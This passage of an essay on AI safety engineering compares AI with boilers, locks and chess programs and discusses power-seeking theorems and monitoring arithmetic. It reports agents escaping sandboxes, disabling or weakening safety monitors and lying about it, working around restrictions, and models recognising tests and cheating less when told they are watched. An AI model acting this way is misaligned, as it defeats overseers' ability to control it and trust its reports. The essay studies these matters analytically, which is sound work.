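Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, generalised the chess argument in *Unpredictability of AI* (2020). If a person could predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions, even if they know its ultimate goals. Yampolskiy counts this among several impossibility results that limit what AI safety can achieve.

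Yampolskiy's argument shows that builders cannot know, for every situation, which action the system will take. But to be safe, they need to know only that its action will always be acceptable, and they can sometimes prove this without knowing which acceptable action it will take. A beginner cannot predict Deep Blue's next move, but can be confident that it will not move a bishop like a knight, because the program chooses only among legal moves.

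Engineers have proved limits of this kind for software that matters more than chess. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, always does what its specification says, assuming among other things that the hardware works properly. The proof holds however ingenious or unpredictable the programs running on top of seL4 are. Engineers can likewise write a program simple enough to prove things about and put it between an unpredictable system and the world. Rice's theorem of 1953, which people sometimes cite as an objection, doesn't rule this out. It implies only that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some interesting property.

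This protection depends on how accurately the proof describes the world. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, researchers in Britain, used an automatic search to design an electronic circuit that would produce a regular oscillation without the usual timing components. One of the circuits it found picked up a signal from a nearby computer instead of generating its own, using the tracks on the circuit board as a radio aerial. A valid proof that treated those tracks only as wires would have ruled this out. The search was also much less intelligent than the two researchers, and a more capable one should be better at finding whatever the description omits.

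The limit must also restrict something that matters. Developers can guarantee that a language model will produce only text, but that text may be a command that deletes a company's records or a message that persuades an employee to delete them. A few pages of rules define every legal chess move, but nobody has written rules that define which messages are harmless.

### Checking and finding

Builders may not need to foresee how a system will solve a problem if they can check its solution. Checking a solution is often far easier than finding one. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed an audience that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is 193,707,721 multiplied by 761,838,257,287. Cole reportedly said that finding the factors had taken three years of Sundays. The audience could confirm them by watching him do one long multiplication on a blackboard, without having to trust him or know anything about his method.

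In 2026 this worked for some of the hardest problems in mathematics. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down by producing infinite speeds. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Nobody could have followed all their work, but nobody had to, because a computer has checked the proof. In early November a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of its run. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), this means that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

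Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, has certified the Aaronson–Ambainis proof. The part of Lean that checks proofs is small, and it applies the same rules whether the proof comes from a student or a superintelligence. Here, at least, people can safely use the work of a mind they cannot predict. This is a better answer to Wiener than Samuel's was, because people can take as long as they need to understand a result if nobody acts on it until a checker has passed it.

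Checking a proof by machine requires an exact specification, though. A proof checker needs the theorem in symbols, and it certifies the statement those symbols express, which may not be quite what people wanted to know. The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem accepts a blow-up under a smooth outside force, and OpenAI's proof uses such a force. Whether a fluid could blow up without an outside force was a separate question. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge settled it in November with their own heavily AI-assisted proof, as Terence Tao relates in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). (Buckmaster also says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.) In mathematics it was easy to state the second question and answer it too. Freon also passed, in front of an audience,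 every test its makers had thought to set, but those tests did not cover its effect on the stratosphere.

Most of what people would want from a very capable system has no specification, or only a rough one. No program can certify that a business plan is honest or that a treatment will do more good than harm over twenty years. Even when experts can read every line of a piece of work, checking it can be harder than producing it. In 2012 a programmer accidentally introduced a flaw, later called Heartbleed, into OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The flaw went unnoticed for two years, even though the code was public. A flaw that a more capable system had reason to hide could presumably last longer.

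A certificate also covers only the product. Even if the answers that OpenAI's models submitted on ExploitGym were correct, checking them would not show how the models had behaved while looking for them. Agents can do little harm while searching for a proof inside a sealed computer, but they can do more while searching for a cure if they need to order chemicals.

Engineers also rely on understanding why something works, which checking alone does not provide. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. Their concern was mathematics rather than safety, but the distinction applies to both. Someone who knew only that a kettle's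 switch was certified to work with the lid closed, and not why it works, would have no reason to worry about an open lid. People can sometimes gain the understanding later. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had already gone through the proof and understood it. That took them weeks at most, but they were studying a single argument that did not change while they read it.

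Builders can often name a hazard in broad terms. OpenAI, for example, knew that a model might get out of its sandbox. An engineer who can name a kettle's hazard largely knows what to change, but knowing that a model may escape does not show how it would do so. A more capable system can find routes that its builders would not have thought of however long they tried. This hardly matters for a chess program, because its builders know its goal and the rules confine its moves. The third working assumption fails for a general agent whose goals its builders cannot read and which works among people and computers that no set of rules describes. Any limits the builders set must then hold against plans they cannot anticipate, including plans to get around those limits if the agent has a reason to make them.

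## Machines that pursue goals, and safeguards that meet resistance

The fourth working assumption is that a device does not act against its safeguards. A steam boiler, for example, has a safety valve, a spring-loaded plug that lifts when the pressure gets too high. The spring may rust, or a stoker who wants more speed may tie the valve down, as some crews did on nineteenth-century steamboats, but the steam never interferes with the valve. The assumption is so obviously true of boilers and bridges that engineers rarely write it down, even though much of the arithmetic behind a safe design depends on it.

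### One fault in a million

Suppose a fault must get past three barriers before it hurts anyone, and each barrier misses one fault in 100. If the barriers fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same fault is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. At a plant with ten such faults a year, a fault would hurt someone about once in 100,000 years.

Now put behind the barriers a system that selects its actions to reach a goal on the far side. It has a million possible routes, each with the same one-in-a-million chance of being open all the way. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one is open is

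1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

The barriers are as good as before, but there is a 63 percent chance that they leave a gap the system can find. A boiler would run the same risk over a million independent faults, but at ten faults a year those would take 100,000 years to occur. A computer program may check a million possibilities in an afternoon.

The assumptions behind this figure rarely hold exactly. Routes that share parts tend to be open or closed together, which lowers the chance that at least one is open, while barriers that share parts tend to fail together, which raises that chance. Three barriers that always failed together would protect no better than one, and 300 independent routes would then give a 95 percent chance of a gap.

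The calculation also supposes that searching is free. Suppose instead that each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of alerting somebody who stops the system for good. The system must then find an open route before anyone notices, and its chance of doing so is about

0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.001

So a rather poor monitor cuts the risk from 63 percent to 0.1 percent, whereas a fourth barrier as good as the others would cut it only to about 1 percent. But this works only against a system that has to try a route to learn whether it is open. A system that could work that out beforehand might need only one attempt, so the same monitor gives less protection as the system becomes more capable.

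### A chess robot and its off switch

This matters only if the system has some reason to get past its safeguards. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) gave the best-known argument that it will have one. He argued that a harmless goal does not make a system harmless, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is turned off, so by its own standard it should prevent that. More computing power would improve its game, so it should acquire some. It would play less chess if someone changed its goal, so it should protect the goal it has. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the part about the off switch and explain it to friends, and that some adults in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to object.

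Omohundro called these tendencies drives and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He doubted that barriers alone would counteract them. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that if a barrier obstructs an intelligent system's goals, the system will treat it as a problem to solve.

The argument depends on the robot having a consistent goal, and Omohundro had a reason to expect one. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up anywhere better. A competitor could also profit from such a person through a series of bets. Inconsistencies like this are a disadvantage in markets and in natural selection, and Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to look for its own and remove them. Machines of very different designs would then all maximise expected utility, which means choosing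 the action with the best outcomes on average, weighted by their likelihood.

Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, turned this into two general theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because the same things are useful to all of them. He proposed survival, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, and acquiring technology and resources as examples.

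Deep Blue never resisted being switched off, because its program represented only a chessboard and could only make chess moves. To resist, Omohundro's robot has to know about the off switch and be able to prevent its use. An AI agent working on real computers in 2026 may well meet both conditions.

A chess-playing machine would also have to value chess enough to override any other aims that weigh against seeking power. The philosopher David Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) therefore separates claims that Bostrom's thesis combines. Showing that power would be useful to an agent does not show that the agent will pursue it, still less that it will do so to the point of permanently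 disempowering humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which often seek power without trying to destroy every rival.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Some researchers have tried to replace the argument about the chess robot with a proof. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use Markov decision processes, simplified worlds with a finite number of states and actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

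A simple example shows how the proof works. An agent can let itself be switched off permanently, or it can go to any one of three rooms and stay there. The rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these four final states in 24 ways. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will choose the state with a reward of 3. That is the off state in only 6 of the 24 assignments, so in the other 18 the best policy avoids shutdown. With 99 rooms, the best policy would avoid shutdown in 99 percent of assignments. The general theorem is that if one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, at least as many assignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller, whatever rewards one starts with.

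Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, *R*(*s*) is what it gets just for being there, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each later step counts. The average runs over the reward functions the agent might have. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is off has a power of 1/2, and one that can settle in either of two states has 2/3. With *n* states to choose from, all one step away, the figure is *n*/(*n* + 1). A second option therefore adds about 0.17, but a hundredth adds only 0.0001. So an agent could have good reason to avoid shutdown and very little reason to conquer the world. (The sums come out differently for a goal such as making as many paperclips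 as possible, because then every extra ton of steel counts.)

The theorem is correct, but it applies only to an agent that behaves optimally in a finite world it can fully observe. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximizes only its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to carry over to real trained systems but did not prove it. They also conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

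The word "most" in the theorem also needs care, because it gives every deal of the rewards equal weight. Thorstad's best objection uses this. He replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland added 97 states to the three rooms in the toy case, it would hold the top reward in 97 percent of deals, so most agents would walk in and stay. If they would, the danger is easy to fix. If they would instead stay out because one way of counting sheep is much like another, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents do.

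This seems to rule out using the theorem as a forecast. A trained system's values depend on its training, which does not assign rewards at random. Turner has come to a similar view. In an essay on the site turntrout, he writes that the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems.

### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow replies to Bostrom on Bostrom's own terms. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, grants that its desires might be a random draw from all possible desires, and asks what it would probably do. Given any two complete plans, one that keeps Sia alive and one that does not, Sia with random desires is exactly as likely to prefer the second as the first. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would be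 irrational because it would delay the milk.

Gallow does find that Sia would lean towards plans that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires, and towards choices that lead to more choices. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), by Southan, Ward and Semler, disputes the second tendency, arguing that an agent does not act irrationally merely by dropping a goal. Preferring further choices is also different from wanting to survive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it is still alive. More of the possible plans begin with roulette, so if Sia picks a plan at the outset and sticks to it, it will probably start by playing roulette.

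Gallow's result is weaker than it looks, because two complete plans can be equally likely even when nearly all plans begin the same way. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia sees a new prize every day, and the game ends when it takes one. If there are 100 prizes and Sia is equally likely to want each one most, it will let the first one go 99 times in 100. If nearly every useful plan in the real world began with getting past an off switch, Sia would probably begin that way too. Whether nearly every plan does begin that way depends on the world, not on rationality. Gallow concludes that people need to study what AI systems actually want, which seems right.

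This dispute is about whether agents with unknown goals would seek power in general. The fourth working assumption can fail for a more ordinary reason. If a safeguard blocks a task that someone has given an agent, the task itself gives the agent a reason to get round the safeguard, even if the agent has no wish to survive after the task is done. Turner has a similar concern. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he doubts that language models will threaten humanity unprompted, but worries about people turning them into agents and giving them large projects. Most of the testing incidents of 2026 also began with an ordinary task.

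### Opponents that adapt

Engineers and doctors have dealt with adaptive opponents before, and the simplest are bacteria. In 1948, British doctors reported a trial of streptomycin, the first effective drug against tuberculosis. Many patients improved and then got worse, because the drug killed all but the few bacteria that happened to resist it, and those multiplied. The remedy was to give two or more drugs at once. Suppose one bacterium in ten million resists each drug and a patient carries a billion. A single drug leaves about 100 survivors. Two drugs that work in unrelated ways leave a survivor in only about one in 100,000 patients.

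Independent barriers can hold even against a very large search if the opponent has to beat them all at once. When patients took drugs one after another, or stopped treatment too early, bacteria could overcome the drugs one at a time, and some strains now resist several.

Burglars can study a lock before they try to pick it, which bacteria can't do with a drug. In 1790 the London locksmith Joseph Bramah put a padlock in his shop window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. Nobody did until 1851, when the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs opened it after about 51 hours spread over 16 days. The lock had not changed in those 61 years. Its perfect record had mostly shown that nobody as good as Hobbs had tried. Likewise, a safeguard's record against today's AI systems is weak evidence that it will hold against a more capable one.

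Firms also adapt to rules. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The cars behaved differently because they were being tested, although people at the company had intended this. Longer official tests would not have exposed the software. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

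### What security engineers already know

Because of opponents like these, security engineers gave up the fourth working assumption long ago. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security engineers still assume their opponents know the design. They give each program only the access it needs, and they hire people to test their systems by attacking them. By the standard adopted here, a bank vault already differs in kind from a kettle, because it has to withstand people who are trying to defeat it.

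Governments have begun to adapt these habits to AI. In October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for "control incidents", in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the operator's controls. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, the agencies urge operators to attack their own control measures before relying on them, and to route any network access that agents need through a monitored gateway.

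A bank can keep burglars outside, but an AI agent is useful only if people let it in. It is more like an employee, and institutions have found dishonest employees harder to deal with than thieves. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001, and at one point the bureau assigned him to look for the traitor. Developers who use one copy of a model to check another run a similar risk, because if both copies have the same fault, the second is not an independent check. The builders of a mind more capable than their own also can't count on being about as clever as their opponent, as security engineers usually can.

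In other ways, AI developers are much better off than a bank. No bank can train its cashiers to lose interest in stealing, test the same cashier with the same open safe a thousand times, or read a cashier's thoughts. Developers can do some version of each with an AI system, though none reliably. Security engineering therefore addresses much of the problem, but security engineers have little experience with an opponent that is already inside the system they are protecting, more capable than they are, and partly made by the people guarding against it.

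### Whether the danger needs ambition

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard University, argues that an intelligent machine need not be an opponent. He says people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. In his view, the two go together in humans because natural selection produced both, but intelligence does not require wanting anything. Turner and colleagues cite Pinker among those who suspect that the worry comes from treating machines as if they were people.

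Pinker is right about intelligence, and Bostrom would agree, since the orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. But Omohundro's robot would resist being unplugged without any wish to dominate people, because its goal is to play chess and it can't do that when it is switched off. To answer this, Pinker would have to show that capable systems will have no goals, or only goals that never conflict with a safeguard. Some systems may well have no goals. Gallow wonders why a machine that writes emails or directs air traffic should want anything, and much existing technology is useful without having desires. However, developers now train models to keep working at long tasks until they succeed, and that produces something enough like a goal to cause trouble.

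Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent much of his career trying to build machines with general intelligence, thinks the danger comes from one design, the reward maximiser. In *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) complains that Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat every mind as a reward maximiser and then blame AI in general for what one might do. He prefers David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's idea of open-ended intelligence, in which a mind develops by organising itself in close contact with a changing environment. He also complains that people often discuss arguments that a terrible outcome is possible as if they showed it to be likely.

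The second complaint is fair against some uses of Turner's theorem, but the first proves less. An agent that wants only to finish one form, and not to maximise anything, still has a reason to work around whatever stops it. A maximiser would also guard against unlikely future interruptions. An open-ended mind might lack a fixed purpose, but its builders would then know even less about what it would want, which makes the third working assumption harder to satisfy without restoring the fourth.

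### Limits, monitors and the evidence of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that systems may misbehave, but expect limited access, monitoring and fail-safes to contain them. One example in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Automated trading probably played a part, and regulators afterwards extended the use of circuit breakers, which halt trading in a share whose price moves too far. Circuit breakers are a good model of a safeguard because the rule is simple and runs at the exchange, where trading programs have no access to it.

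The arithmetic of monitoring also favours them, as long as someone stops the system when monitoring finds a problem. Stopping it can fail even when the system doesn't resist. The Israeli news site ynet, drawing on reports by Reuters and Bloomberg, described a 2026 case at OpenAI in which monitoring detected within minutes that an agent had connected to the internet from a test environment that should have been isolated. The automatic stop then failed, and the agent carried on for more than two hours. An ordinary engineer would recognise this as a broken fail-safe and know what to do about it.

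The evidence on whether systems act against their safeguards is mixed. Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it. Earlier in the year, Google DeepMind's *Gram (2026)* tested Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them an incentive to sabotage something. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of runs, in many cases because they were overeager to pursue the goal or play a role. In simulated tests of covert sabotage at an AI company, Anthropic found that several models intervened without permission but disclosed what they had done. Disclosure matters because people can usually reverse an intervention they know about.

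There is also evidence the other way, some of it from real work. The Vanguard USA, relaying a report by The Verge, describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October, in which agents weakened safety monitoring while writing code. One of them then denied it when the user asked. Both agents seem to have found a justification in their instructions or materials, so neither case shows a plan to escape control, but both left the monitoring weaker. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026) describes an outside test in which agents instructed never to give up worked around one restriction after another. The testers said the agents ran on Argon, which the affected organisation could not confirm. If they did, the model that left its monitors alone in Google's tests was much less restrained under different instructions.

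Good test results are also hard to interpret when a model can tell it is being tested. thezvi finds evidence in both directions on how much this affected Argon's scores, and quotes a passage of reasoning in which Argon decides not to cheat because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI. The decision was right, but Argon's reason for it would not apply where nobody was likely to find out.

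Developers' own safety arguments rest on more than access limits. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, Anthropic (2025) relied partly on evidence that its models were weak at deception on complex tasks and had no consistent dangerous goals, and partly on monitoring. These three safeguards are not independent, because a model that became good at deception could also distort the evidence about its goals and evade monitoring. Anthropic asks in the report whether deception could be distorting its evidence. If a model really is weak at deception, such distortion is unlikely, and Narayanan and Kapoor's measures should then work about as well as they expect.

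The fourth working assumption therefore fails for any agent that pursues goals and can understand and affect its safeguards. Some agents in 2026 already meet this description, though they seldom act against their safeguards and people have so far been able to stop them. Unlike a bank facing burglars, the builders of such an agent could in principle make the assumption true again by training it to leave safeguards alone even when they prevent it from finishing its task. They would then need to know that the training had worked, but they cannot tell from the parameters, and a model that had learned to leave safeguards alone only when someone was watching would pass the same tests.

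## Learning from failure, and failures that allow no second attempt

Most of what makes modern boilers safe was learned from earlier boilers that exploded. Builders who cannot read a system's goals or trust all its tests might still hope to learn from its mistakes in the same way. The fifth working assumption is that people survive a failure, find out what caused it, and build the next device differently.

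### How boilers stopped exploding

High-pressure steam engines spread along American rivers in the early nineteenth century, and their boilers often blew up. Nobody was sure why. One popular theory was that water touching red-hot iron gave off hydrogen, which then exploded. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia built experimental boilers, partly with federal money, and burst some of them on purpose. Its committee rejected the hydrogen theory and showed that a gradual rise in pressure was enough to tear a boiler apart.

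Congress passed a weak steamboat safety law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852. The second required regular inspections, licenses for engineers, and one safety valve on each passenger steamer placed where the crew could not tie it down. Explosions continued, and in April 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana*, which was carrying several times its permitted load, exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people.

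These laws did not cover factories. In March 1905 a boiler at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shot through the roof, and 58 people died in the collapse and fire. Investigators blamed a crack in a seam where two plates overlapped, in a place no inspector could see. Massachusetts wrote new boiler rules in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers followed with a code that most states eventually adopted. Much of the code depends on one formula for a cylindrical boiler:

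stress in the plate = pressure × radius ÷ thickness

At ten times atmospheric pressure (about 1 megapascal), the plates of a boiler with a radius of 75 centimetres and walls 12.5 millimetres thick are under a stress of 60 megapascals. The steel of the time broke at about 380 megapascals, more than six times that stress, ignoring weakness at the seams. The boiler code required a margin of at least five, to allow for rust, hidden cracks and anything else this calculation left out. Engineers have since reduced the margin to 3.5 as steel and inspection have improved.

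It took most of a century and thousands of deaths to get from the first boiler explosions to the boiler code. The process worked because each explosion left wreckage and people able to examine it, and because the next boiler was similar enough for the lesson to apply.

### Half a million rides a week

Driverless cars show the same process in AI. Waymo, a sister company of Google, found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo made the comparison itself, but the difference is too large to be luck over that distance.

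Waymo's cars still make mistakes that a human driver probably wouldn't. On 11 November California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its cars kept running in cities, where they give more than half a million rides a week. By the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one before it had a fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

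A good record on city streets had not shown how the cars would behave at a freeway closure. This is a small case of evidence failing to carry over to new conditions, and it did little harm because Waymo could take the cars off the freeway while its engineers worked on the problem. Once they solve it, they can send the correction to the whole fleet, whereas every human driver has to learn separately. (The whole fleet also shares any fault that they have not found.)

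### Early ignorance and late entrenchment

Learning from failure has a known weakness even for ordinary technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

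Lead in petrol was one of Collingridge's examples. In 1921 Thomas Midgley found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. A few firms could have dropped the additive then at little cost. By the time researchers had established what low levels of lead do to children, carmakers had built engines that needed leaded petrol and refiners had built plants to make it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

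Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply, and watching them closely enough to notice errors early. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. With leaded petrol, late correction was expensive but possible, and governments eventually paid for it. But if a system could stop people from correcting it, no amount of money or political will would make late correction possible, so Collingridge's advice would apply most strongly before anyone builds such a system.

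### The argument that alignment must work the first time

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI at the point where some system first becomes able to stop people from retraining it or switching it off. Developers can learn from their mistakes only before that point, but they need their methods to work after it. If the first such system is pursuing something incompatible with human survival, nobody will be left to build an improved version.

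Yudkowsky and Soares expect the methods to fail at this point because a system that would resist correction as soon as it could succeed may, until then, behave exactly like one that would never resist. A more capable system will also have options that no earlier system had, so earlier tests cannot have covered them.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task with launching a space probe, which engineers cannot call back for repairs. One example is NASA's Mars Observer, launched in 1992. Parts of its propulsion system came from designs with a good record in Earth-orbiting satellites, which use them soon after launch, but on the way to Mars they sat for eleven months. Investigators concluded that propellant had probably leaked past some valves during that time and ruptured a pipe when controllers pressurised the tanks, three days before arrival.

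NASA, however, lost only a probe. It launched another in 1996, with copies of several of the same instruments, and that one worked. The argument about AI requires a failure that destroys the ability to try again, which is a much stronger condition than losing control of one system. OpenAI's models escaped from their sandbox in July 2026, but people were still able to correct them. A system might be able to evade one laboratory's staff but not governments, other companies and their AI systems acting together. There may therefore be many thresholds, and people could survive a failure at the lower ones. This weakens the idea of a single first attempt, but it doesn't remove the last threshold, at which nobody is left who can correct the system.

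### What a clean record proves

Developers would like to test a system so thoroughly that they could rely on it at the first attempt. Suppose it fails in a fraction *p* of cases, independently each time. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any value of *p* that would make such a clean record less than 5 percent likely. The limit is where

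(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean trials show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 percent. To show that it is below one in a million, the tester needs three million trials without a failure.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. American roads then saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's cars had covered about that distance by June 2026. Injury crashes are common enough to compare with confidence, but deaths are so rare that even 275 million miles without one would only just be enough. Each change to the software also makes it less clear that the earlier miles still count as evidence.

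For rarer failures, testing would take impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a typical requirement for flight control, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. One copy of software that just met this standard would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

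Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined whether engineers could meet the standard by fixing each fault as it appeared. Learning from failure slows down as a device improves, because the device fails less often. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the standard, and would wait about 340,000 years for the last one to appear.

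Aircraft makers therefore supplement testing with arguments from the design, since they know how the parts work and can limit what each can do. Developers of trained models know much less about how their products work, so their case for safety depends more on tests. They can run far more tests than an aircraft maker can, but their products also get far more use. A model that handles a billion requests a day and fails once in a million requests will fail about 1,000 times a day. That many wrong recipes may be tolerable, but that many competent attempts to escape would not be.

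Good average performance can also hide unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than with text.

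These figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the questions from ones that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Even so, a 97 percent success rate per step is too low for a long task. An agent that took 100 such steps and could not correct its mistakes would complete the task about one time in 20. Agents do correct many of their mistakes, which is a small-scale example of the fifth working assumption.

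### Tests that a model can recognise

The 3/*n* rule requires the trials to be representative of real use, but trials on a language model may not be, because the model may be able to detect that it is being tested.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 records of models at work, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell the two kinds apart. Given one record of each kind, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human judges. Larger models seem to be better at this. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the ability grows with model size as a power law, so each doubling of size multiplies it by the same factor.

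A language model's answers do not always show that it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose parameters are public. In every one they found a direction in the internal activity that separated test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance, yet at least 94 percent of each model's answers gave no sign of recognising a test. The two sets of prompts also differed in subject and style, so the direction may partly reflect those differences. They also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs referred to being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

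Tests provide less evidence when a model can recognise them. If a model misbehaves only in situations it classifies as real, and it recognises 80 percent of tests, then only 600,000 of three million clean trials are evidence of how it behaves in real use. The upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour in real use rises from one in a million to five in a million. The tester could correct for this by running five times as many trials. But if the model recognises every test, testing fails because none of the trials count.

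Present models fall somewhere between these cases, and they can behave worse in tests than in real use, the opposite of what people fear. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of the test cases and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real ones.

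The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of this. When a model correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its materials, it succeeded 22.8 percent of the time, presumably because it took the genuine warnings for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then ran an experiment to check this. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose sharply raised its success rate, and telling it the wrong one sharply lowered it.

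It is not reassuring that a model behaves worse in tests than at work if it was trying to do what it thought the testers wanted. A model with a better idea of what they want would look better than it is. This may have begun to happen. In November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) described an experiment with Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest public model, on a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut the model's cheating from 34 percent of runs to 7 percent. The same line had hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose cheating fell from 57 to 53 percent. These figures are tentative, because they come from a single task and an experiment that took a couple of days.

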